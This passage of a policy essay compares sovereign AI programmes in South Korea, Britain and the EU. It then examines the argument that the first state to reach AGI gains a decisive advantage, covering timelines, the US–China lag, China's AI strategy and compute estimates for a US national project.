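The government also wants the public to use domestic models in everyday life. Its 2027 budget proposal included 250 billion won for "AI for Everyone", a chatbot service that uses Korean models and could handle about 10 million users a day (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). The service needs a competent model but not one at the frontier.

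Korea's ministry took some of its advice from the companies. Ryu said contestants had told officials that the country would need to pool its resources to compete at the frontier. The contestants understand the technology better than most civil servants, but they are also likely to apply for the money. Bae gave a broader reason, that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it could widen greatly, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

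In the Assembly, Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party objected that about 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion of private investment could create a 16-trillion-won monopoly. He also complained that the ministry would not hand over its draft budget, although Bae offered to let him read it. Kim Seon-min of the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party asked how much of the venture the public would own. According to *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"* (이, 2026), Bae replied that the ministry had not decided. Until it settles the public's share and who will hold the weights, it is unclear whether the Korean state will acquire a frontier model or only help to pay for one.

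Another opposition member, Kim Jang-kyom, asked how the government could hope to match Mythos when it could not get access to it. Bae conceded that the government had no access but called frontier AI a strategic national asset that Korea had to secure, according to 이 (2026), in *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"*. The lack of access weakens Bae's case less than Kim intended, because a country with reliable access to Mythos would have less reason to build its own model.

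박 (2026) reported in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* that the Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. Since the vote covered all government spending, it is weak evidence of what members thought of the AI programme. The science ministry received 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The newspaper did not name the frontier programme, but the sum and the purposes nearly match the ministry's request, so the programme probably kept its funding. The ministry could choose a developer as early as February 2027, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (2026).

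### Britain's stakes in start-ups

Britain's programme began with advice from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the government in January 2025. He recommended that the country increase its public AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. He also proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would work with private companies to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI.

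A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* reported that ministers had committed £2 billion to the twentyfold expansion and up to £500 million to the Sovereign AI Unit, and had launched Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. The unit's fund opened in April 2026. It made its first equity investment in Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure, and gave six other start-ups time on public supercomputers. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* reports that the fund went on to invest in three start-ups in total and expects to pay between £1 million and £10 million for a typical stake.

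£500 million would buy 50 stakes of £10 million each. That could be a sensible way to help young companies, but it would not pay for a frontier model, since the chips for Grok 3 alone would cost about $5 billion on Berg and Ho's figures. Britain is buying computing capacity and a share of possible future profits. If a British start-up reaches the frontier, the state may own a small part of it, without any right to the weights.

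British start-ups may not lack money. The science and technology department told Computer Weekly (2026) that they had raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025, twelve times the size of the state's fund. The department justified the fund by saying it would draw on capabilities that only a state has. The most convincing example is access to a public supercomputer, because a start-up may struggle to afford to rent that much capacity. The law firm CMS similarly defended the unit, arguing that it concentrates on shortages of computing power, data and talent that are hard for markets to solve.

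The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, wanted ministers to go further and redistribute the returns from public investment in AI, according to City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs ‘British winners’*. It worried that a few technology firms would gain too much power. Small stakes in start-ups would do little to prevent that, regardless of who received the dividends.

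A parliamentary committee questioned the goal itself, asking for a definition of sovereign AI capability, an assessment of how much Britain had and a way to measure it. DSIT, the science and technology department, replied by letter. The requests are reasonable for a £500 million fund, because a count of investments cannot show whether the country has become less dependent on foreign suppliers.

### Europe's computing centres and the "CERN for AI"

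CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954, partly because none could easily afford one alone. People who call for a "CERN for AI" want countries to pool money and talent in the same way. Some imagine a public laboratory whose own researchers would build advanced models. Others want shared computers that outside researchers and companies could use.

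The European Union has moved towards shared computing facilities. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment. She compared its "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI, to CERN. The comparison is only partly accurate. Visiting scientists use CERN's accelerators, but CERN publishes its results, whereas a company that trains a model in a gigafactory could keep the weights. The €200 billion is a target that depends heavily on private investors, so it is not comparable to the money in South Korea's budget.

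By June 2026, the EU was setting up gigafactories and smaller "AI factories" to give businesses and researchers broad access to advanced computing, according to *Proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). Whether anyone trains a frontier model on these machines will depend on who brings the researchers and data.

In a 2024 report on competitiveness for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued that it was too late for Europe to create full rivals to the big American cloud companies. He still recommended more public computing power for AI and European control of the most sensitive cloud services.

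The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a law proposed on 3 June 2026, contains both ideas. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to give public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service is protected enough from foreign control, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Tripling capacity over that period means growth of about 17 to 25 per cent a year. If other regions grow faster, the EU's share of the world's computing power could shrink even if it meets its target.

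### The dispute over the European proposal

The US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American businesses, attacked the proposal within two weeks. Some of those businesses could lose public contracts in Europe if the law passes. Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026), in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Gamble*, argued on its behalf that the Commission had confused control over a system with the location of its supplier's headquarters. In their view, American companies' open standards and security expertise already help European governments keep control of their data. They predicted that preferences based on nationality would raise prices, slow innovation and make European industry less competitive, but they did not estimate the size of these effects. They proposed rules based on the risk of each service, regardless of the supplier's nationality.

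The Chamber is right that being based in Europe doesn't make a service secure. A small European provider could have weak defences or depend on American software. But a supplier's nationality does affect one important risk, because a government can give orders to companies under its jurisdiction. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant can make an American provider hand over data that it stores abroad. A European ministry can reduce this risk by encrypting its data and keeping the keys, but encryption would not help if the US government ordered the company to suspend the service.

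Wilson Sonsini describes the criteria as a way for public bodies to assess foreign control, while the Chamber says they would restrict American companies' access to the market. The effect depends largely on how strict the final rules are and how many services they cover. Most of the market could stay open if the strictest tests apply only to defence, policing and similar work, but the Chamber's warning about prices becomes more plausible if ordinary office software has to pass them too.

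The European Data Centre Association welcomed the proposal and praised its measures to encourage investment in data centres (EUDCA, 2026). It also has an interest, since its members build and run them. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have an equal say and must agree on a text before it becomes law, according to a summary of the proposal in the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*.

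### Whether the money can buy independence

Public budgets for sovereign AI are small compared with those of the leading companies. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year. At that rate, it would spend South Korea's $3.5 billion in 16 days. The comparison is a little unfair, because Microsoft's data centres serve customers worldwide, while South Korea wants to train one model.

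A better comparison is with the cost of a training run. South Korea's budget proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won, about $2.85 billion, for its 10,000 chips. That would pay for about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a little over half of Berg and Ho's estimate for Grok 3, given the price and performance of Nvidia's older H100 and their assumptions about the length and efficiency of a run. Vera Rubin chips should do considerably more for the same money. But the Korean model will not begin training before 2027, and Grok 3 came out in early 2025.

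The model could therefore be out of date when it arrives. In The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), Choi Kyoung-jin, director of an AI policy centre at Gachon University, noted that the foundation model contest was itself an attempt to reach the frontier. Officials said AI had advanced faster than they expected. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of the Assembly, replied that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the contest began, and that Korea had lacked a strategy.

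Bae defends the older project by arguing that industry often needs a cheap, fast, secure model suited to a particular job, which need not be a frontier model. This argument is convincing for a factory that inspects parts, but less so for general office work, where people can easily switch to something better. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expected companies and public institutions to make that switch if the frontier programme succeeded.

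If a government wants a national model in case it loses access to foreign ones, an older model may be good enough. A hospital that loses its American model would rather have last year's Korean one than nothing. But a foreign open-weight model could serve the same purpose, and the Korean frontier programme aims to match Chinese models that anyone can already download. To justify the expense, the programme's supporters need to show that downloading is not enough. They could argue that Chinese companies may stop publishing their weights, that a foreign model may contain hidden faults, or that a country needs people who know how to train a replacement. The last argument seems the strongest, because the skills would remain useful even if the model was disappointing.

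Duplication is easier to fix. Choi warned against paying twice for the same datasets and suggested that upgrading existing models might be quicker than starting again. The Korean ministry has accepted part of this criticism, since the frontier programme would concentrate chips and talent that the contest divided among rivals, and it is considering incentives for the contest's finalists to join. Competition still had some value because five teams could try different designs, and Motif's result suggests that officials might not have picked the best developer at the start. European countries face the same choice on a larger scale, and shared computing centres save them some of the cost of separate national ones.

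None of these programmes ends dependence on American chips. More than four-fifths of South Korea's planned frontier investment would go on Nvidia hardware. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter widely read in the chip industry, considers Korea the clear leader in sovereign AI and calls Nvidia its largest supporter. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the idea, since each new national programme is also a new customer.

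Buying chips is still safer than renting a model. If the United States stopped exports, chips already in Korea would keep working for years, whereas a company can withdraw access to a hosted model immediately. Korea also has some bargaining power, because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that Nvidia's chips need. Domestic chips would make Korea more independent, and Upstage has worked with the Korean chipmaker FuriosaAI to run its model on FuriosaAI's chips. During the October hearing, Kim Seon-min asked Bae for a plan to use Korean chips in the frontier programme, and he agreed to provide one.

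## The argument that the first state to get there wins

South Korea and Britain are funding their own AI largely to reduce foreign suppliers' hold over them. That reason hardly applies to the United States, whose companies already build the leading models. Advocates of an American national programme have to show that a private lead isn't enough, and they usually argue that the first state to hold AGI will gain a lasting advantage over all the others.

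The US-China Commission's members left parts of this reasoning unstated. A complete version needs six premises:

1. AGI, or something more capable, is near enough to plan for.
2. The first state to hold it gains an advantage that others cannot soon undo.
3. A rival state is racing for it.
4. A government programme would get there sooner than companies alone.
5. The rival's response would not cancel the gain.
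6. The government would hold the technology safely and lawfully.

This section tests the first three of the argument's six premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all six are true at only about 26 per cent. The premises are not really independent, since a rival that is racing is also more likely to respond forcefully. A programme might also be worth having as insurance even if one premise fails. Still, a person can find every premise plausible and reasonably doubt the conclusion.

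### How near AGI is

Forecasts made in 2026 run from the late 2020s to the middle of the century, partly because they are about different kinds of AI. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, meaning a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. They expected the "first general AI system", which must also be able to assemble a model car, in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI more strictly, as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected it in 2050. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack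 Clark gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

The second half of the Commission's definition requires a system to beat the sharpest human minds at every task, which is stricter than any of these. A forecaster could expect weakly general AI in 2028 and the Commission's AGI much later without contradiction.

The premise only requires AGI to be near enough to plan for, and governments plan for epidemics and wars they consider unlikely in any given year. A modest chance of AGI within a decade justifies studying the problem, training officials and protecting model weights. Buying the hardware for a crash programme is harder to justify. If AI chips last about five years, a programme that started in 2027 would have to replace all of them four times before 2050, the median expert's date. If Clark is right, the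 programme might still be hiring staff when the important event happened. A crash programme suits dates in between, such as the Metaculus estimate of 2032, better than either extreme.

### Getting there first and staying ahead

The first state to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, meaning the ability to impose its will on rivals, only if it stayed ahead for long enough and turned better AI into something rivals could not resist, such as new weapons or control of their computer networks. Barnett and Scher list keeping the lead and converting it into a decisive advantage as separate challenges for a US national project. They also ask how anyone could measure the lead, which officials would need to know before relying on it.

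The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. For those four years only the United States had the bomb, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from building one or force the Soviet army out of eastern Europe. Spies inside the project had helped to shorten the American lead.

Supporters of the premise can reply that an atomic bomb does not help anyone design the next bomb, whereas AI may help to design better AI. The process would go roughly like this:

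1. A developer trains a model that can do much of an AI researcher's work, such as writing code, planning experiments and interpreting the results.
2. The developer runs thousands of copies of the model at once.
3. The copies find ways to get a better model out of the same chips.
4. The developer trains that better model, which is also a better researcher, and starts again.

A follower that still relied on human researchers would fall further behind every month, though how far is uncertain. Experiments use up chips, and a large training run can take months however well it is planned, so progress might speed up for a while and then slow down. The state with more compute could run more copies of its AI and test more of their ideas. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, accepted this part of the argument before a House committee. Chan (2026) wrote in *Testimony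 of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to AGI.

Other forces narrow a lead. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and a follower can save years by learning which approach worked. It can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. Stealing the leader's weights closes the whole gap in current models at once, although the thief still needs chips to run the stolen model and skilled people to build the next one. A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone the same benefit.

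Ideas also flow from followers to leaders. According to USCC's *Two Loops*, DeepSeek's R1 model helped to popularise two techniques that are now standard in leading models: the mixture-of-experts design, which saves computation by activating only the relevant parts of a model, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

A secret national programme could block some of these channels. Nobody can distil a model that only cleared officials may use. But the programme's researchers would lose what they now learn from outsiders, and the programme would be an obvious target for spies.

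### What a lead of a few months is worth

Suppose that AI capability doubles every *T* months, and that a follower reaches each level *L* months after the leader. During those *L* months the leader's capability doubles *L*/*T* times, so the leader is always ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*).

If capabilities double every four months, a leader four months ahead is twice as capable as the follower. If they double every month, the same lead makes the leader sixteen times as capable.

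Suppose capability is measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of a skilled person's work. When the leader's model can do a 40-hour job, about a week's work, the follower's can do a 20-hour job in the first case but only a two-and-a-half-hour job in the second.

| Follower's lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
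| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |

The gap would take time to open. If both sides are doubling their capability every four months, the leader might be only twice as capable as the follower when its model becomes good enough to speed up research. If its doubling time then falls at once to one month, the leader is about 5.7 times as capable after two months and sixteen times after four. The follower then reaches the same threshold and speeds up too, so the ratio stays at sixteen.

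In this example the follower is never more than four months behind. For the gap to keep widening, the leader would have to keep improving at a faster rate than the follower, perhaps because it had more chips. If the leader doubled its capability every four months and the follower every six, the leader's advantage would double every year. If distillation or theft instead cut the lag to one month while capability doubled monthly, the leader would be only twice as capable, as it was when progress was slow. Faster progress therefore helps the leader only if the follower's lag does not shrink in proportion.

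The model makes three large assumptions. It treats capability as a single number, although a system can be excellent at hacking and poor at planning. It assumes that doubling continues indefinitely, but if progress stopped, the follower would catch up *L* months later. It also assumes that the lag stays constant when research speeds up, which is doubtful because the lag could grow if the leader became more secretive or shrink if the follower became more determined.

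Most importantly, the calculation covers capability but not power. A sixteenfold advantage might let a state find and repair the flaws in its own networks while exploiting those of its rivals. It might also achieve little against a country with nuclear missiles on submarines, unless the AI could find the submarines. The premise needs an account of how the leader would turn its advantage into power within the months available. Factories, armies and weapons tests may not speed up as much as software research does.

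### How far behind Chinese developers are

Estimates of the lag vary with the skill and the models compared. Chan said in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were behind the American frontier by "several months or more". Epoch AI's figure of four months, from May 2026, is the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, wherever their developers are. The two gaps are related because many leading open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, but they are not the same, since some Chinese developers keep models closed and some American ones publish theirs.

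In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models that covered this skill. They concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity and other critical areas.

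Five months is not much less than six, so this is weak evidence that the gap is closing and better evidence that a lead can be hard to use. For about five months, a few American organisations had access to a hacking ability that no Chinese model was known to match, and they did not gain a decisive advantage. Then a comparable ability became available to anyone with enough hardware, and the committees estimated that a user could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. The comparison rests on an American competitor's report. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, found only that Zhipu's model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

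If the lag is four to six months and capability doubles every four months, the leader is between 2 and 2.8 times as capable. That lead is useful commercially and militarily, but it is hard to see how it would let one great power dictate to another. The actual lead may be larger, because companies test models privately before release and the public can compare only released models. Even so, the premise of a decisive advantage depends mainly on AI research speeding up in the future while the lag stays as long as it is now.

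Compute is the best reason to expect the lag to last. USCC compared the models that used the most training compute in each country in 2025, according to public data:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Most training compute | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (xAI's Grok 4) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max) |
| Capital spending on AI by large technology companies | At least $350 billion | Less than $40 billion |

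Grok 4 used about 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max. The spending gap is less certain than the table implies, because Bank of America put Chinese spending at $98 billion, which would cut the American lead from about nine times to less than four. On either estimate, the difference in resources looks much larger than the difference in results. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and cost a quarter as much to use.

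There are two competing explanations for how Chinese developers manage this. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, often through fraudulent accounts. Chan agreed that these campaigns were serious and that companies should prevent them, but argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. He pointed to work in Chinese laboratories' technical papers that American researchers recognise as genuine innovation. If the committees are right, American companies could lengthen their lead considerably by policing their customers, but if Chan is right, Chinese developers would soon produce similar models anyway.

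Chips are a firmer limit, though not an absolute one. According to UA.News, the Commission found in its 2026 report that China had not overcome its weaknesses in logic chips, memory chips and chipmaking equipment, or matched CUDA, the software most developers use to program Nvidia's chips. Chinese buyers get around some of the restrictions. The Select Committee accused China of using "sophisticated smuggling networks" to obtain restricted chips (Pearson, 2026, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*).

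China is also making more of its own chips. Chan cited figures showing that domestic products made up 41 per cent of its AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. Huawei planned to produce 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese company, planned 500,000. Because the United States and its partners restrict sales of the best chipmaking machines, Chinese factories have to push older ones beyond their normal use, which raises costs and spoils more chips. Chan expected individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's, but he thought greater volume and better ways of linking chips together would let Chinese AI keep improving. In his view, export controls slow China now but may speed up its chip industry later.

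### What the Chinese state is paying for

Chinese leaders consider AI a national priority. At a Politburo session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for a nationwide mobilisation to achieve technological self-reliance, with an "independent and controllable" ecosystem of hardware and software, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI+ Initiative", which sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government.

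The Chinese state also spends heavily. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, although data centres in those regions were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity, USCC noted. Officials subsidise customers' use of models that are already cheap. State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help the leading developers survive heavy losses while charging low prices, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. A new $138 billion national venture capital fund has robotics among its main targets.

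China spreads its AI support across many provinces, companies and customers, and officials encourage developers to publish. A government that wanted AGI before anyone else would probably instead concentrate scarce chips in one or two developers, keep their weights secret and care little about the price of using an existing model. Chan described one Chinese effort as "a Manhattan Project-like program", but its aim is a largely self-sufficient chip industry, which China would want with or without AGI.

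*Two Loops* offers an explanation of what China gains by publishing models. USCC's researchers describe two cycles that feed each other:

- In the digital cycle, a Chinese laboratory publishes a model, outside developers adapt it, and other laboratories build on the improvements. By the end of 2025, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.
- In the physical cycle, a factory or robotics company puts one of these models to work. The work produces data that nobody could collect from the internet, and engineers use the data to improve the model, which makes it worth using in more places.

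A factory in Guangdong, for example, used AI and high-definition cameras to inspect products, which cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Small, specialised models are often good enough for this kind of work, so a shortage of the best chips does less harm. The strategy could make China richer and stronger without a Chinese company training the world's most capable model.

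The strategy has not yet won China the market, according to the researchers' own figures. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 per cent of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, against 28.3 per cent in the United States, although its data on China were less complete. American models received 93 per cent of worldwide visits to large language model websites in August 2025. Neither figure measures AI use in factories, where the researchers expect China's advantage to appear.

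The two cycles complicate the premise that the first state to reach AGI wins, because a rival that already uses more AI might gain more from the technology. A believer in decisive advantage would answer that real AGI could also design the factories and robots. That may be right, but it assumes a very capable system and enough time to build its designs.

### What officials and companies say about AGI

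The clearest Chinese statements about AGI come from companies. Chan named DeepSeek and Alibaba as firms that talk about trying to achieve it. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point on the way to superintelligence. American executives say similar things, and few people treat their remarks as proof of a US government programme. However, a Chinese company has less freedom to refuse its government, so if it built AGI, the state could acquire the technology more quickly.

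Official language is harder to interpret. In the draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the Chinese government promises to "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence", and lists AI agents and robots among the areas to work on. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is the usual translation of AGI, but in official documents it has the looser, industrial meaning that USCC's researchers describe. Company founders can use the same term for a machine that matches people at everything, so translating it as "AGI" rather than "general AI" can make an industrial policy look like a race to build such a machine.

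The emphasis on factories and robots is also compatible with an interest in AGI. Many Chinese researchers think an intelligent system must learn by acting in the physical world, and they regard robotics as a likely route to AGI. Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that language models need such contact to understand how the world works. *Two Loops* warns that American policy pays little attention to this route because American investors are betting on ever-larger language models. Officials who subsidise robots may therefore not need to choose between ordinary industrial aims and progress towards AGI.

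### Whether China's restraint is a choice

Most specialists who have written on the question doubt that the Chinese government is racing for AGI. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to improve many industries. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as competing "on a different axis" by focusing on deployment. Marielle Düh argues in Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* that Beijing is concentrating on the spread of AI and on global influence.

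Their agreement is some evidence, but they rely on much the same public plans, speeches and company announcements, which would not reveal a secret programme. Garrison Lovely complained that the Commission's 2024 report offered no evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, and that complaint is still reasonable two years later. The public record since then contains far more evidence of state support for AI, but little that the state's goal is AGI.

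It is harder to explain why China has taken this path. *Two Loops* leaves open whether China really prefers it or is adapting to a shortage of chips. Rhodium Group links the focus on deployment to China's recognition of its own constraints, and MERICS observes that the emphasis on sovereignty is fairly recent. Official documents used to call for international cooperation, and the change came after the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI. If the shortage explains the strategy, Chinese leaders might start a race for AGI once they had enough chips. The present evidence would then point to a rival that can't race yet. That would be a reason to maintain export controls, but it would weaken the case for an emergency programme, since the controls would already be delaying China.

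Supporters of a programme could also drop the claim that Beijing is racing, and argue instead that a Chinese company might reach AGI soon after an American one, or before it, and that the Communist Party could then take control of the result. This argument is easier to defend because it assumes only capable companies and a powerful state, and China has both. But it gives less reason for haste, because a government that must beat a crash programme has to accept risks that would be foolish if its rivals were companies several months behind and short of chips.

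Officials could watch for signs of a Chinese race to AGI. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. That might be a commercial decision, as some Chinese developers already require large business users to negotiate separate licences. The evidence for a race would be much stronger if Chinese laboratories also stopped publishing the weights of their best models and the state moved scarce chips from many companies to one.

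## Whether a government programme would be faster than companies

Even if China were racing for AGI, an American programme would help only if it reached AGI sooner than American companies would. The commissioners said little to show that it would. The most careful estimate comes from Berg and Ho, who calculated in July 2025 that a national project could bring the growth of training compute forward by about two years. They were estimating what was physically possible, and neither recommended nor predicted such a project.

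### How Berg and Ho arrive at two years

They start with an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year, or about 0.8 per cent of GDP. They imagine the government spending it for three years, and they convert the money into one very large training run:

1. A fifth of the budget goes on costs other than hardware, which leaves 80 per cent for chips.
2. In the first year, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, the figure for Nvidia's H100. Each year after that, a dollar buys 30 per cent more. The three budgets together therefore buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times as much computing power as the first one alone.
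3. All the chips work on a single run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed.
4. The run uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. They are less precise, but the chips process them twice as fast.

Multiplying these together gives

0.8 × 3.99 × (244 × 10⁹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

Berg and Ho check the result against what American companies would probably buy anyway. They value the AI hardware already in the country at about $99 billion, after writing it off evenly over four years. They expect companies to buy about $230 billion more each year, assuming that Nvidia's revenue stays on trend and the American share of the world's AI compute doesn't change. The existing and new hardware together would equal about 27 million H100s, enough for a run of roughly 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹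 lies between the two results and is about 500 times the compute of Grok 3.

An earlier Epoch AI study asked whether developers could keep quadrupling the compute of their largest runs every year and reach 3 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade. The national project would reach roughly that size by the end of 2027. At a fourfold annual growth rate, gaining two years takes 16 times as much compute. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the chips of rival companies would give the largest project four to five times as much, or about one year's growth. The rest of the gain seems to come from the third step, in which every chip works on the same run. Developers normally keep many of their chips for serving customers and testing ideas, and a national project would also need a lot of them for research.

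The electricity estimate is the weakest part of Berg and Ho's analysis. They estimate that 27 million H100s would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They assume that a server with eight H100s needs 10,200 watts, that overheads such as cooling add 10 per cent, and that chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. They also assume 40 per cent utilisation, and their total seems to require that the chips draw only 40 per cent of their rated power as well. That is probably too low, because utilisation measures useful arithmetic, and a chip waiting for data still uses electricity. At full power, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts.

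More compute also doesn't bring AGI forward proportionally. Before a very large training run, developers do smaller ones to find out what will go wrong, and these take time however much money is available. Berg and Ho suggest that this was partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. They don't account for the risk that a war over Taiwan or a huge government order could make chips scarcer or more expensive.

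### The companies' budgets in 2026

An Apollo-sized budget no longer looks large next to company spending. Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results of 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. That is almost as much as the $732 billion that Berg and Ho's imagined project would spend in three years.

The companies' $725 billion equals about 2.4 per cent of American GDP, using the GDP that Berg and Ho's figures imply. That is six times the Manhattan Project's share and three times NASA's in their most expensive years. The companies' total is somewhat too high for this comparison because it includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and data centres abroad, but it also leaves out what other developers spend on their own data centres.

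If the government added $244 billion a year to the companies' spending, the total would rise by about a third. If compute rose in proportion, the extra third would equal about two and a half months of growth at a rate of fourfold a year. Even that assumes the money would buy more chips, but it might only raise the price of the chips that factories can already make.

The government's existing supercomputers would give a national programme a modest start. Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, a presentation from the Idaho National Laboratory, reports that the Department of Energy's machines can perform more than 4 × 10²¹ low-precision operations per second, using about 230 megawatts. That power is about 3 per cent of Berg and Ho's lower estimate. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, has been especially vocal about the gap in the government's AI supercomputing, according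 to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

### What a state can add besides money

Companies can build data centres quickly. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, whereas power stations of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years. If electricity is the bottleneck, a state can do things that a company can't, such as approving a power line across many owners' land or ordering a turbine maker to serve one customer first.

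Berg and Ho propose two ways to find 7.4 gigawatts. The project could take over most of the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity they found on order for 2027, and use the Defense Production Act to get the equipment sooner. Or it could expand a site already under construction, at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, and requisition electricity from nearby plants. Either plan would cost little compared with the chips. But data centres were going to use much of the new gas power anyway, so the project would be taking some of its power from them. And if the true demand is nearer 18.5 gigawatts, the new gas plants would supply less than half of it.

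A DX rating, which would give the programme priority for chips, has the same limitation. It would not increase the supply, so it would help only if one large training run were more useful than several smaller ones.

Faster permits increase the total supply, but they don't require a national project. Pooling chips probably does, because rival companies are unlikely to hand their chips to one another, and antitrust law might stop them if they tried. By Berg and Ho's figures, pooling is also worth more than anything else the government could offer.

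### What pooling would cost

In November 2024, a few days after the Commission's report, the policy writer Dean Ball published *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* in Hyperdimensional, listing things the commissioners had not explained. Several concern the possibility that pooling would require merging the leading AI companies. The companies have different technical approaches, and somebody would have to choose between those approaches. Many of their employees are not American citizens and might not qualify to work on a secret project. The government was also investigating some of the companies whose resources it would be combining on antitrust grounds, and trying to break up Google.

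Choosing an approach is the most serious of these problems. When Ball was writing, OpenAI had just released o1, a model that gets better answers by using more compute after a user asks a question. Until then, companies had focused mostly on larger training runs. The two methods need different data centres, because computers that answer questions should be near their users, while a training cluster can be almost anywhere. Ball doubted that the Defense Department would find the right mix of the two. When companies compete, one can try a new method while the others keep using the old one, then copy the new one if it works. A single project could run competing teams internally, as the Manhattan Project did with different ways of enriching uranium, but the same managers would decide when to stop funding each team.

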